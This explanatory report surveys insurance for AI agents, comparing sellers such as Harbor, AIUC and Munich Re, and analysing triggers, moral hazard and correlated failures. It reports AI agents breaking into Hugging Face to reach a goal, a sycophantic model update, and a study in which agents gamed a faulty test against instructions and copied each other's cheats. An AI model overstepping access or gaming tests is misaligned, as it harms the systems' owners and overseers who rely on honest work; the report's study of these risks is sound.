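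Courts have settled this kind of dispute before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers fought over whether two planes hitting two towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. The courts reached different answers for different insurers, because only some had agreed to a policy form that defined what counted as one event.

### What triggers a payment

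An insurer pays only if what happened meets the policy's definition of a covered event, known as the trigger. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* treats the trigger as the central issue for insurers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It argues that the agents had not malfunctioned, because breaking in was the most efficient way to reach the goal they had been given. A policy limited to malfunctions might therefore not cover a similar loss.

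Harbor's "unauthorised actions" category would probably cover an agent that broke into another company's systems. It fits the date-format refunds less well, because they broke none of the bank's rules. The bank would have to claim for them as incorrect actions, and the policy would need to define an incorrect action.

Klaimee says its cover starts when an AI agent acts on its own, according to Coverager. Under that wording, a bank could have trouble claiming for a wrong $7,200 refund that a human reviewer had approved. Reviewers can miss a lot of errors, so a bank should want its insurance to cover the errors they approve. Santos didn't say whether Harbor's policy does.

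Cowbell, an American cyber insurance company, has described in more detail what would trigger its cover. From 1 January 2027 it plans to sell AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The trigger is an "AI Incident", which the policy defines to include an AI system exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate or unsafe output, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

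Cowbell's list of potential cover includes misdirected transactions, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. It also includes two losses missing from Santos's summary: runaway charges for using AI, and "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's AI account at its expense. Cowbell would also cover claims for bodily injury and property damage. Harbor has no separate category for those claims, which would matter more to a hospital or a warehouse than to a bank.

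### Whose money pays the claim

Insurance Business wrote that Harbor would put up "its own money", but later tagged Sellers's profile of Elechiguerra "MGA" and "insurance capacity". The tags support Santos's statement that insurers carry the risk.

Both accounts could be partly true. Some MGAs take a small share of each risk, which gives insurers more confidence in the MGA's pricing. If Harbor took 5% of a $2 million claim, it would pay $100,000 and the insurers would pay $1.9 million. Santos did not mention a share, so it is safest to assume that the insurers would pay everything.

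It is unclear whether Harbor is licensed to sell insurance. American states generally require a firm that sells or underwrites insurance to hold a licence, but no public record of one for Harbor has been found. The company may hold a licence under a different legal name, work under a partner's licence or still be applying. A bank could ask for the licence number and check it with the state regulator. It should also ask the insurer to confirm that Harbor may issue policies on its behalf.

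A licence in one country wouldn't cover all three of Harbor's regions. A Brazilian company, for example, generally has to insure risks in Brazil with an insurer authorised there. Harbor would therefore need a Brazilian insurer, or a foreign one with a local licence, to insure a Brazilian bank's agents.

The insurer may not bear the whole cost. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover money from whoever caused the loss. If an outside developer built the agent, the insurer could pursue that developer, but only up to the liability cap in the developer's contract with the bank.

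### If Harbor's own check fails

Santos told Exame that the cover remains valid if Harbor's controls fail, because insurance has to pay when prevention doesn't work. Without that promise, a client that relied on the controls would lose its insurance when it needed it.

But a check that misses an error is different from one that isn't running. A bank might switch the check off during busy periods, or set it to let refunds through during an outage. Insurers often require a policyholder to keep certain controls working, and can refuse a claim if it doesn't. A bank should get Santos's promise written into the policy, with a clear list of the controls it has to keep on.

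If a defect in Harbor's software allowed a loss, the insurer might also try to recover its payment from Harbor. That would be awkward, since Harbor chose the client and set the price on the insurer's behalf, and the contract between them may rule it out. If it doesn't, a $2 million claim could cost Harbor the equivalent of a fifth of its seed funding.

### If the insurers withdraw

An insurer can stop supplying capacity to an MGA, usually after a notice period, because claims are too high or because it no longer wants that kind of business. Policies already sold normally stay in force until they expire, because each client's contract is with the insurer. But Harbor could not renew them with that insurer and would have to find another. Its software could keep running in the meantime, but clients whose policies had expired might have no insurance for losses the software failed to prevent.

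Late claims could be the biggest problem. If Harbor's liability cover is claims-made, as E&O policies usually are, the bank needs a policy in force when the customer claims. Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier in May 2028, the insurer withdraws and the bank's policy ends on 30 June, and the customer sues in September. The bank has no cover unless it bought an extended reporting period, which lets a policyholder report claims after the policy ends, or a new insurer agreed to cover earlier mistakes. The bank would be wise to agree the price of that extension before buying the policy.

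The bank's ordinary insurance might not cover AI losses. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude them, according to reporting by The Information cited by CSIS.

An insurer's insolvency is more serious than its withdrawal from the market, because an insolvent insurer may not pay claims it already owes. State guarantee funds protect some policyholders, but generally not those of surplus lines (non-admitted) insurers, which often provide specialist AI cover. For example, Cowbell's Prime One, a cyber policy that expressly covers AI incidents, is non-admitted and has limits of up to $10 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cowbell debuts Prime One cyber insurance with AI and quantum risk cover* (2026).

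### What Harbor has not disclosed

The Exame interview left out the policy's exclusions, insurers, limits, deductibles and prices, and Harbor does not appear to have disclosed any of them by early December 2026. The exclusions could remove much of the coverage that the six categories seem to provide. A bank in talks with Harbor can presumably ask for a draft policy, and competitors also keep most of their prices private.

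Liability policies often exclude obligations that a company accepted only by signing a contract. The bank owed the retailer $100 per late dispute only because it had promised to pay this in their contract. If Harbor's policy contained such an exclusion, its cover for breaches of service levels would be worth little.

Insurers also commonly exclude problems the policyholder knew about before buying the policy. An insurer could use Harbor's log of blocked actions to argue that the bank knew about the problem.

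### AIUC and its standard

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has disclosed more about how its insurance works than Harbor has. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led AIUC's $15 million seed round in July 2025, and Fortune lists the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other investors.

Unlike Harbor, AIUC planned to sell mainly to AI companies, so that they could protect their business customers. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC said its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and were backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", which it did not name. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, an article on a recruitment site, says the insurance is provided through Lloyd's of London.

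To qualify, an AI company has to meet AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. It contains more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor examines the company every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman was the first approved auditor. BSI, the British standards organisation, also audits companies' policies and operating controls for the certificate, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

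The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and how much of the surrounding system to include. A bank buying an agent should check that the certificate covers that agent, its tools and its model version.

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings.

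AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. That argument is only partly convincing if other insurers supply the capital, because they would pay the claims first. AIUC would lose future commission and perhaps its insurers' support, which is a real incentive but acts more slowly. Harbor has a similar conflict, since it measures the agents, sells the controls and prices the insurance.

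### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026 AIUC announced the first policy based on AIUC-1, for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. The policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, for example if an agent gives a caller incorrect information, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial losses from hallucinations, as well as data leaks.

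ElevenLabs reports that 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories confirmed its agents' robustness, but it did not say how many tests they failed. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. By the rule of three, even passing every test in a category would only rule out failure rates above about 0.7%. The tests simulate attacks and known failures, so agents may fail less often in ordinary calls.

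It also isn't clear how many agents the policy covers. Businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, but the company invites customers to get their own agents certified separately, so a customer's agent may not be insured. ElevenLabs says an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer, whose agent answers questions about property, finished in four weeks. It didn't name the insurer or state the policy's limit.

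AIUC has since raised more money. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, puts the amount at $40 million but doesn't say whether this includes the original $15 million. In July 2026, AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI published a report that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in policies that don't mention AI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help sell new insurance.

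### Armilla, Munich Re, Mount and Klaimee

Armilla tests AI models for weaknesses before it insures them and checks whether the client manages risk in line with international standards. It declines some business, including anything involving medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Phil Dawson, who leads Armilla's AI policy work, described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy.

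Munich Re insures companies that design AI and companies that use it. The best-known form of its aiSure product backs a supplier's guarantee of how well a model will perform. If a supplier guarantees that its model will be right 95% of the time and it is right only 90% of the time, Munich Re reimburses what the supplier owes its customer, without anyone having to prove that the supplier was careless.

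That works well for a model that gradually gets worse, but less well for a rare, expensive fault. The bank's refund agent makes 120,000 decisions a year, so 2,000 wrong refunds are 1.7% of the total. If the agent made no other errors, it would still be right more than 98% of the time and would meet a 95% guarantee, even though the bank had lost $3 million.

Mount sells liability insurance to companies that use AI agents. According to its Y Combinator profile, it scans an agent's workflow and attacks it to find weaknesses. Mount calls itself a "carrier", which normally means an insurer that bears the risk itself. It doesn't appear to have said where its capital comes from, so a buyer should check who would pay the claims.

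Klaimee offers a risk evaluation, a certificate, a financial guarantee and liability insurance in under 24 hours, according to its Y Combinator launch post. The directory NeuronFeed says Klaimee scans public data, asks 30 questions about how the customer manages its AI, and runs more than 100 behavioural tests on each agent. But 100 tests without an error would only rule out error rates above about 3%, or 3,600 errors a year for the bank's refund agent, so Klaimee would have to rely heavily on other information or charge a lot for the uncertainty.

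The table compares what is publicly known about the six sellers.

| Seller | Who it insures | What triggers payment | How it assesses risk | Who supplies the capital | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | Companies that use agents | Six kinds of failure, with no published definitions | Agent's design, records and tests, repeated after changes | Unnamed insurers | None known |
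| AIUC | Mainly AI companies, to protect their customers | Agent failures such as incorrect information and data leaks | AIUC-1 audit and quarterly tests | Unnamed insurers, reportedly through Lloyd's | $50 million |
| Armilla | Companies that sell or use AI | AI errors, depending on the policy | Model tests and a review of risk management | Lloyd's underwriters | $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Companies that design or use AI | Often performance below an agreed level | Technical review of the model | Munich Re | None known |
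| Mount | Companies that use agents | Liability for an agent's actions | Scans and simulated attacks | Not named | None known |
| Klaimee | Companies with AI agents | An agent acting on its own | Public data, 30 questions and over 100 tests | Arranged by Algorithmic Insurance Services | None known |

A maximum limit is only what a seller might offer its best customers, so a bank's new payment agent might not qualify for AIUC's full $50 million. The sellers also insure different losses. Liability insurance from Mount or Klaimee might pay a customer who sued over a wrong payment but leave the bank to cover the loss from 2,000 wrong refunds. Harbor says it covers both, which would make its policy a better fit for a bank's refund agent, provided the policy wording treats the refunds as one event.

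Some companies may not need a separate AI policy. Newsmax reports that Founder Shield, an insurance broker, includes AI malfunctions and hallucinations in professional services policies that cover clients' losses. For an extra premium, the broker can extend the cover to mistakes such as an AI system ordering too much stock.

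## Would insurance make agents safer, and could insurers bear a shared failure?

Insurance could make a bank's agents safer if the insurer keeps checking them and charges more when controls weaken. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, and its record is mostly discouraging because for years insurers did little checking and little to tie prices to controls. Insurers could bear a failure that hits many clients at once only by holding a lot of capital, which makes cover expensive, or by limiting how much of the loss they agree to pay.

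### Who measures and who pays

Harbor argues in Insurance Journal that an insurer that pays for losses has "every reason" to make the measurement rigorous and the controls work. This is partly right. An insurer that expects an agent to cost it $10,800 a year loses money if the true figure is $40,800, so it wants an accurate estimate.

But an insurer can stay in business with prices that are right only on average. If it undercharges 50 banks and overcharges 50 others by the same amount, it breaks even, and none of the 100 banks learns how risky its agents are. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers struggle to price individual risks. Trout works for AIUC, Harbor's competitor, but finished the research before joining.

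An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm it won't pay for. If an agent wrongly refuses 500 loan applicants and none of them sues, the insurer loses nothing. Even when people do sue, the insurer may save more by spending on lawyers than on controls. Trout describes cyber insurers providing lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That may reduce the payout, but it makes the next incident harder to prevent.

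The biggest weakness in Harbor's argument is that Harbor measures the risk while other companies, which it hasn't named, pay the claims. In a hypothetical example, 100 clients each pay a $50,000 premium and Harbor keeps 20% as commission. Of the $5 million total, Harbor earns $1 million and the insurers get $4 million. If Harbor underestimates the risk and claims come to $4 million instead of the expected $2 million, the insurers lose their $2 million margin, but Harbor still earns its $1 million. It also keeps its software fees, and the low premiums may have helped it win clients.

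Insurers often deal with this by sharing profits. If Harbor also received a quarter of whatever the insurers had left after claims, it would earn an extra $500,000 in the good year and nothing extra in the bad one. This would give Harbor a reason to measure carefully. But if claims reached $10 million, the insurers would lose $6 million, while Harbor would earn no less than if claims were $4 million.

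The insurers could also rerun a sample of Harbor's tests or withdraw its authority to issue policies. The threat of withdrawal is powerful because Harbor can't sell insurance without insurers' backing, but they may not know they should withdraw until losses occur. Harbor hasn't said whether it shares profits or whether its insurers audit its work.

### Less careful clients and riskier ones

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured companies to take less care. Suppose a bank's reviewers cost $130,000 a year and reduce the losses its agents cause from $300,000 a year to $100,000. Without insurance, the bank saves $70,000 a year by keeping the reviewers. If it buys a policy that pays all losses above a deductible of $50,000 a year, it bears $50,000 with or without them. It can then save $130,000 a year by dismissing them, while the insurer pays an extra $200,000.

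A higher deductible would help, but the bank would save money by keeping the reviewers only if the deductible exceeded $230,000. At that level, the insurance would cover little except unusually bad years. Charging for the risk works better, because the bank would keep the reviewers if dismissing them raised the premium by $200,000.

An insurer can charge careless companies more only if it can tell which ones are careless. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* explains that if insurers could observe companies' security perfectly and tie premiums to it, insurance would lead companies to spend more on protecting themselves. Insurers can also refuse claims from companies that failed to maintain their security, though that makes the insurance less useful to an honest company that makes a mistake.

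Harbor's software runs alongside the client's agents, so Harbor could notice changes that an annual questionnaire would probably miss, such as reviewers starting to approve cases in five seconds or the bank switching off a check.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier companies to buy more cover. Suppose half the banks in a market have expected losses of $10,000 a year and half have expected losses of $90,000, and an insurer can't tell them apart. Ignoring expenses, it charges each bank $50,000. The safer banks find this too expensive and leave, so the insurer has to charge the rest $90,000.

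Harbor could offer safer banks a lower price by testing each agent. But a bank may know things that Harbor doesn't, such as a plan to let its refund agent approve loans next spring. Harbor's promise to remeasure agents after every change would help, provided the new price applied immediately and not at the next renewal.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would work out which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

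In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this never happened. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires and priced policies by a company's revenue and industry. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then raised premiums sharply.

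*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) drew on interviews with underwriters and American regulatory filings, and found that some insurers' premiums did depend on security, but that applicants could exaggerate how secure they were. The paper modelled when an insurer should check an applicant's answers after an incident, since auditing every claim is expensive but never auditing rewards lying.

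In the most direct comparison of insured and uninsured companies, those with cyber insurance tended to be riskier and more prone to attacks. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) used daily security scores from October 2022 to October 2023 for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. A ratings firm calculated the scores from signs such as exposed network ports and late software updates. The paper concludes that the insured companies were using insurance as a substitute for better defences.

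The results could also mean that companies that already expected attacks were more likely to buy insurance. That would be adverse selection rather than moral hazard, and the comparison doesn't clearly separate the two. Either would be bad for an insurer, but only moral hazard would mean insurance had made companies less safe.

Tom Meurs and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands analysed 481 ransomware attacks, using data from the police and a firm that helps victims. They modelled whether victims paid separately from how much they paid. Insured victims didn't pay more often than uninsured ones, but they paid ransoms 2.8 times as high, according to the research network GÉANT. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that insured victims paid €708,105 on average.

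Attackers may have demanded more after learning that a victim was insured, or the insured victims may have had more to lose. The study also covers the cost of an attack, not prevention. The closest equivalent for a bank's agent would be settling customers' claims too generously because the insurer is paying.

The 65 professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) disagreed about whether insurance makes ransomware victims more likely to pay. The paper's model suggests that both sides can be right, because the effect depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the attackers have stolen sensitive data.

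Some cyber insurers now behave more as the government hoped in 2012. Trout says they continuously scan clients' systems and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. At-Bay, a cyber insurer, sends its clients security alerts. It says, based on its claims data, that a company is 25% less likely to suffer an incident of any kind after fixing the problem behind an alert.

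This service is the closest match to Harbor's, but the claims for it come from At-Bay, which sells it. Companies that fix problems promptly are probably more careful in other ways too, so the alerts may explain only part of the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most cyber policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack rather than prevent one. Even the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, calls the potential of cyber insurance to improve security "still under-realised".

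Agents differ from computer networks in ways that favour Harbor. It can test a copy of a refund agent cheaply, and many of the agent's errors are accidents rather than attacks by criminals who adapt to each new defence. If cyber insurance failed to improve security mainly because insurers couldn't see what their clients were doing, Harbor has a better chance. But Schwarcz and Wolff also blame competition. Careful assessment costs money, and an insurer trying to grow quickly may skip it. A rival that offers cover within a day could put pressure on Harbor to skip it too.

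### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test products and write standards because they were worried about fires from electrical equipment. UL's mark became an informal condition of getting insurance, and building codes later required certified products for some uses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the GovAI report, gives a more recent example. UL studied a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and introduced a standard for it in 1996. The US electrical code required the device three years later. American home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Newer wiring and appliances could explain some of the drop, and insurers no longer fund UL, so the figures are better evidence for good standards than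 for insurance.

UL also differed from Harbor in two ways. Insurers founded UL and would have to pay for fires if its tests were poor, whereas Harbor's insurers rely on Harbor, which also sells controls and probably earns money from each policy. And a bank can change its agent every week, unlike a lamp that UL has certified, so a mark like UL's would quickly go out of date.

### One hundred policyholders

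Even if insurance reduces the number of failures, an insurer also has to worry about how many happen at once. Suppose it has 100 policyholders, each with a 2% chance every year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is:

*100 × 0.02 × $1 million = $2 million a year*

If the failures are independent, the number of losses follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* losses is C(100, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* policyholders from 100. Adding the chances of zero to six losses gives 99.6%, so the insurer would face seven or more losses in only about one year in 250.

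Now suppose all 100 policyholders would fail for the same reason. In 98% of years the insurer owes nothing, and in the other 2% it owes $100 million. The expected loss is still $2 million a year.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 40 policyholders use one AI model, 30 use a second and 30 use a third. Each model has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs each of its users $1 million, and each policyholder also has a separate 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is again $2 million a year.

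| Cause of the losses | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing $7 million or more | Likely size of a very bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | $2 million | 0.4% | About $7 million |
| Half separate, half from three models | $2 million | About 3% | $30 million to $40 million |
| One shared cause | $2 million | 2% | $100 million |

Spreading clients across three models, instead of exposing them all to a single shared cause of failure, makes losses in the worst likely year much smaller. But it makes very bad years more common, because any of the three models can fail.

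The insurer has to hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year, and investors who provide part of it expect a return. Suppose they want 10% a year, and premiums provide the first $2 million. If the losses are separate, $6 million is enough in more than 99% of years, so investors provide $4 million. Their return adds $4,000 to each policy, for a premium of $24,000 before expenses. If the losses share one cause, investors have to provide $98 million, and the premium rises to $118,000 even though the expected loss is the same.

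Selling more policies helps the insurer only if losses are independent. With 1,000 policyholders, it would collect ten times as much in premiums but could lose $1 billion if a single cause affected them all.

A shared cause also makes profit-sharing less effective. There is an 82% chance of ten years without a failure, and Harbor could collect its share of the profits each year before the insurers lost $100 million. The insurers could hold back some of Harbor's commission for several years or make Harbor carry part of the risk. A 5% share of a $100 million loss would be $5 million, half of Harbor's seed funding.

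### Shared models and shared software

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments of the large models on which companies build their agents, according to GovAI. Any of these suppliers can change the behaviour of thousands of companies' systems in a day. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them. A refund agent with the same tendency might more often approve doubtful claims from customers who insisted they were right.

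The same fault would cost some clients more than others. One bank might let its agent refund up to $5,000, and another only $50. Most developers also keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first one fails. This backup helps if the first model stops working, but if the model keeps running and makes bad decisions, the backup is no help until someone notices and switches.

Companies can also suffer losses at the same time without sharing a model. GovAI cites a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. An appeal court could increase many companies' liability with a single ruling, even if their agents had nothing in common.

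Harbor's inventory could show insurers how many clients depend on each model, which nobody systematically tracks across the market. Harbor could then limit how much cover it sells to users of any one model, or advise clients to install the same update on different days, though it hasn't said it does either.

Harbor itself could also cause losses for many clients at once. If a faulty update switched off its pre-execution check, all of its clients could lose that protection together. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the outage cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide, according to Trout. Harbor is far smaller, but its insurers would be covering the same companies that depended on its software.

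Insurers currently deal with shared failures by keeping limits low and excluding some causes, such as large outages at model suppliers. GovAI recommends that they exclude shared risks they can't yet insure, including losses from failures at model suppliers. If Harbor's policy contained that exclusion, a bad model update could cause wrong refunds at 30 banks and leave all 30 without cover for the losses. A bank should check for this exclusion before checking the limit.

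### Cheating that spreads between agents

Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions prohibited.

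When they worked alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

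Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Similarly, when Harbor blocks an action, the attempt may remain where other agents can read it. If a refund agent falsely marked a customer's identity as confirmed, Harbor could block the refund, but another agent could still copy the trick from the shared case notes. Removing blocked attempts from those notes would be a sensible precaution.

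Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted in each network one agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planting to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always carry over to new work.

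The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. An insurer could charge more for teams of agents running on models that copy cheats easily. But it would have to test the agents in teams, because tests of each agent alone would have made GPT-5.6 Luna look much safer than it was in a group.

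All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also shared records, which agents at different banks rarely do. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt that 50 agents at one bank will fail independently, but they are much weaker evidence about failures at 50 different banks. They could become more relevant to different banks as companies' agents start to deal directly with each other.

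### A plan for much larger limits

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the most detailed case for a large market in agent insurance. Its lead author works for AIUC, and AIUC's founders, Kvist and Dattani, are co-authors, so all three have a commercial interest in the conclusions. Other authors work for insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one of the 37 works at GovAI.

The plan has eight parts, and Harbor's public offer is strongest in two of them, risk evaluation and monitoring.

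| Part of the plan | What the plan proposes | What Harbor has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared database of failures and near misses | A database of partners' tests and public data |
| Shared-failure research | Models of events that hit many policyholders | Nothing specific |
| Standards | Minimum requirements that auditors can check | An unpublished framework of 45 risks |
| Contract design | Common definitions, exclusions and triggers | Six kinds of failure, with no published wording |
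| Risk evaluation | Audits, realistic tests and simulated attacks | A central part of its offer |
| Pricing | Test results and usage, plus a charge for shared failures | Prices based on measurement, with no known charge for shared failures |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and advice during the policy | A central part of its offer |
| Incidents and claims | Quick containment, investigation and payment | No published process |

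GovAI argues that by 2030 a single company could buy billions of dollars of cover by combining excess policies from several insurers. Insurers could use test results in place of some of the missing claims history, and a shared database would help them correct their prices. Demand seems strong, since over 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance for generative AI.

AIUC estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though the data are noisy. But the worst incidents became more serious over the same period, and lawsuits now concern deaths as well as wrong refund policies. An insurer offering a billion-dollar limit would care more about the worst incidents than about the average rate.

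The plan also depends on insurers sharing data that each would rather keep to itself. Stand-alone cyber policies have existed since the late 1990s, but major cyber insurers did not form a partnership to pool data until 2021. Cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses from an average breach. GovAI uses these figures to argue that AI insurers must cooperate sooner, but the figures are also a good reason to doubt that AI insurers will do so.

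Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the history of cyber insurance, and want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of waiting for the market. CSIS says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI rather than setting standards for it. The largest advertised limit for stand-alone AI cover is $50 million, so it would have to grow twentyfold in about four years to reach even $1 billion by 2030. That seems optimistic, although much smaller limits would be enough for many refund agents.

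### Losses too large for private insurers

Even GovAI doesn't expect private insurers to provide much cover for disasters costing more than about $50 billion. Its examples include bioterrorism using weapons designed with AI, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. It suggests the companies developing the most advanced models could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It also suggests investors could take on some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. Governments would have to cover most of the rest.

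Insurance for American nuclear power already works somewhat like this. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the next layer. The arrangement gave insurers enough confidence to enter the market. It also gave nuclear companies a reason to watch each other's safety, since they would all have to pay for a serious accident at any one of them.

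A bank's refund agent is unlikely to cause a loss on that scale, but the bank could still lose its insurance because of a disaster elsewhere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their cover for terrorism or stopped selling it, as Trout recounts. Major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required that cover, and the government had to step in. If insurers stopped covering AI in the same way, Harbor's clients might be unable to renew their policies even if their own agents had never caused a claim.
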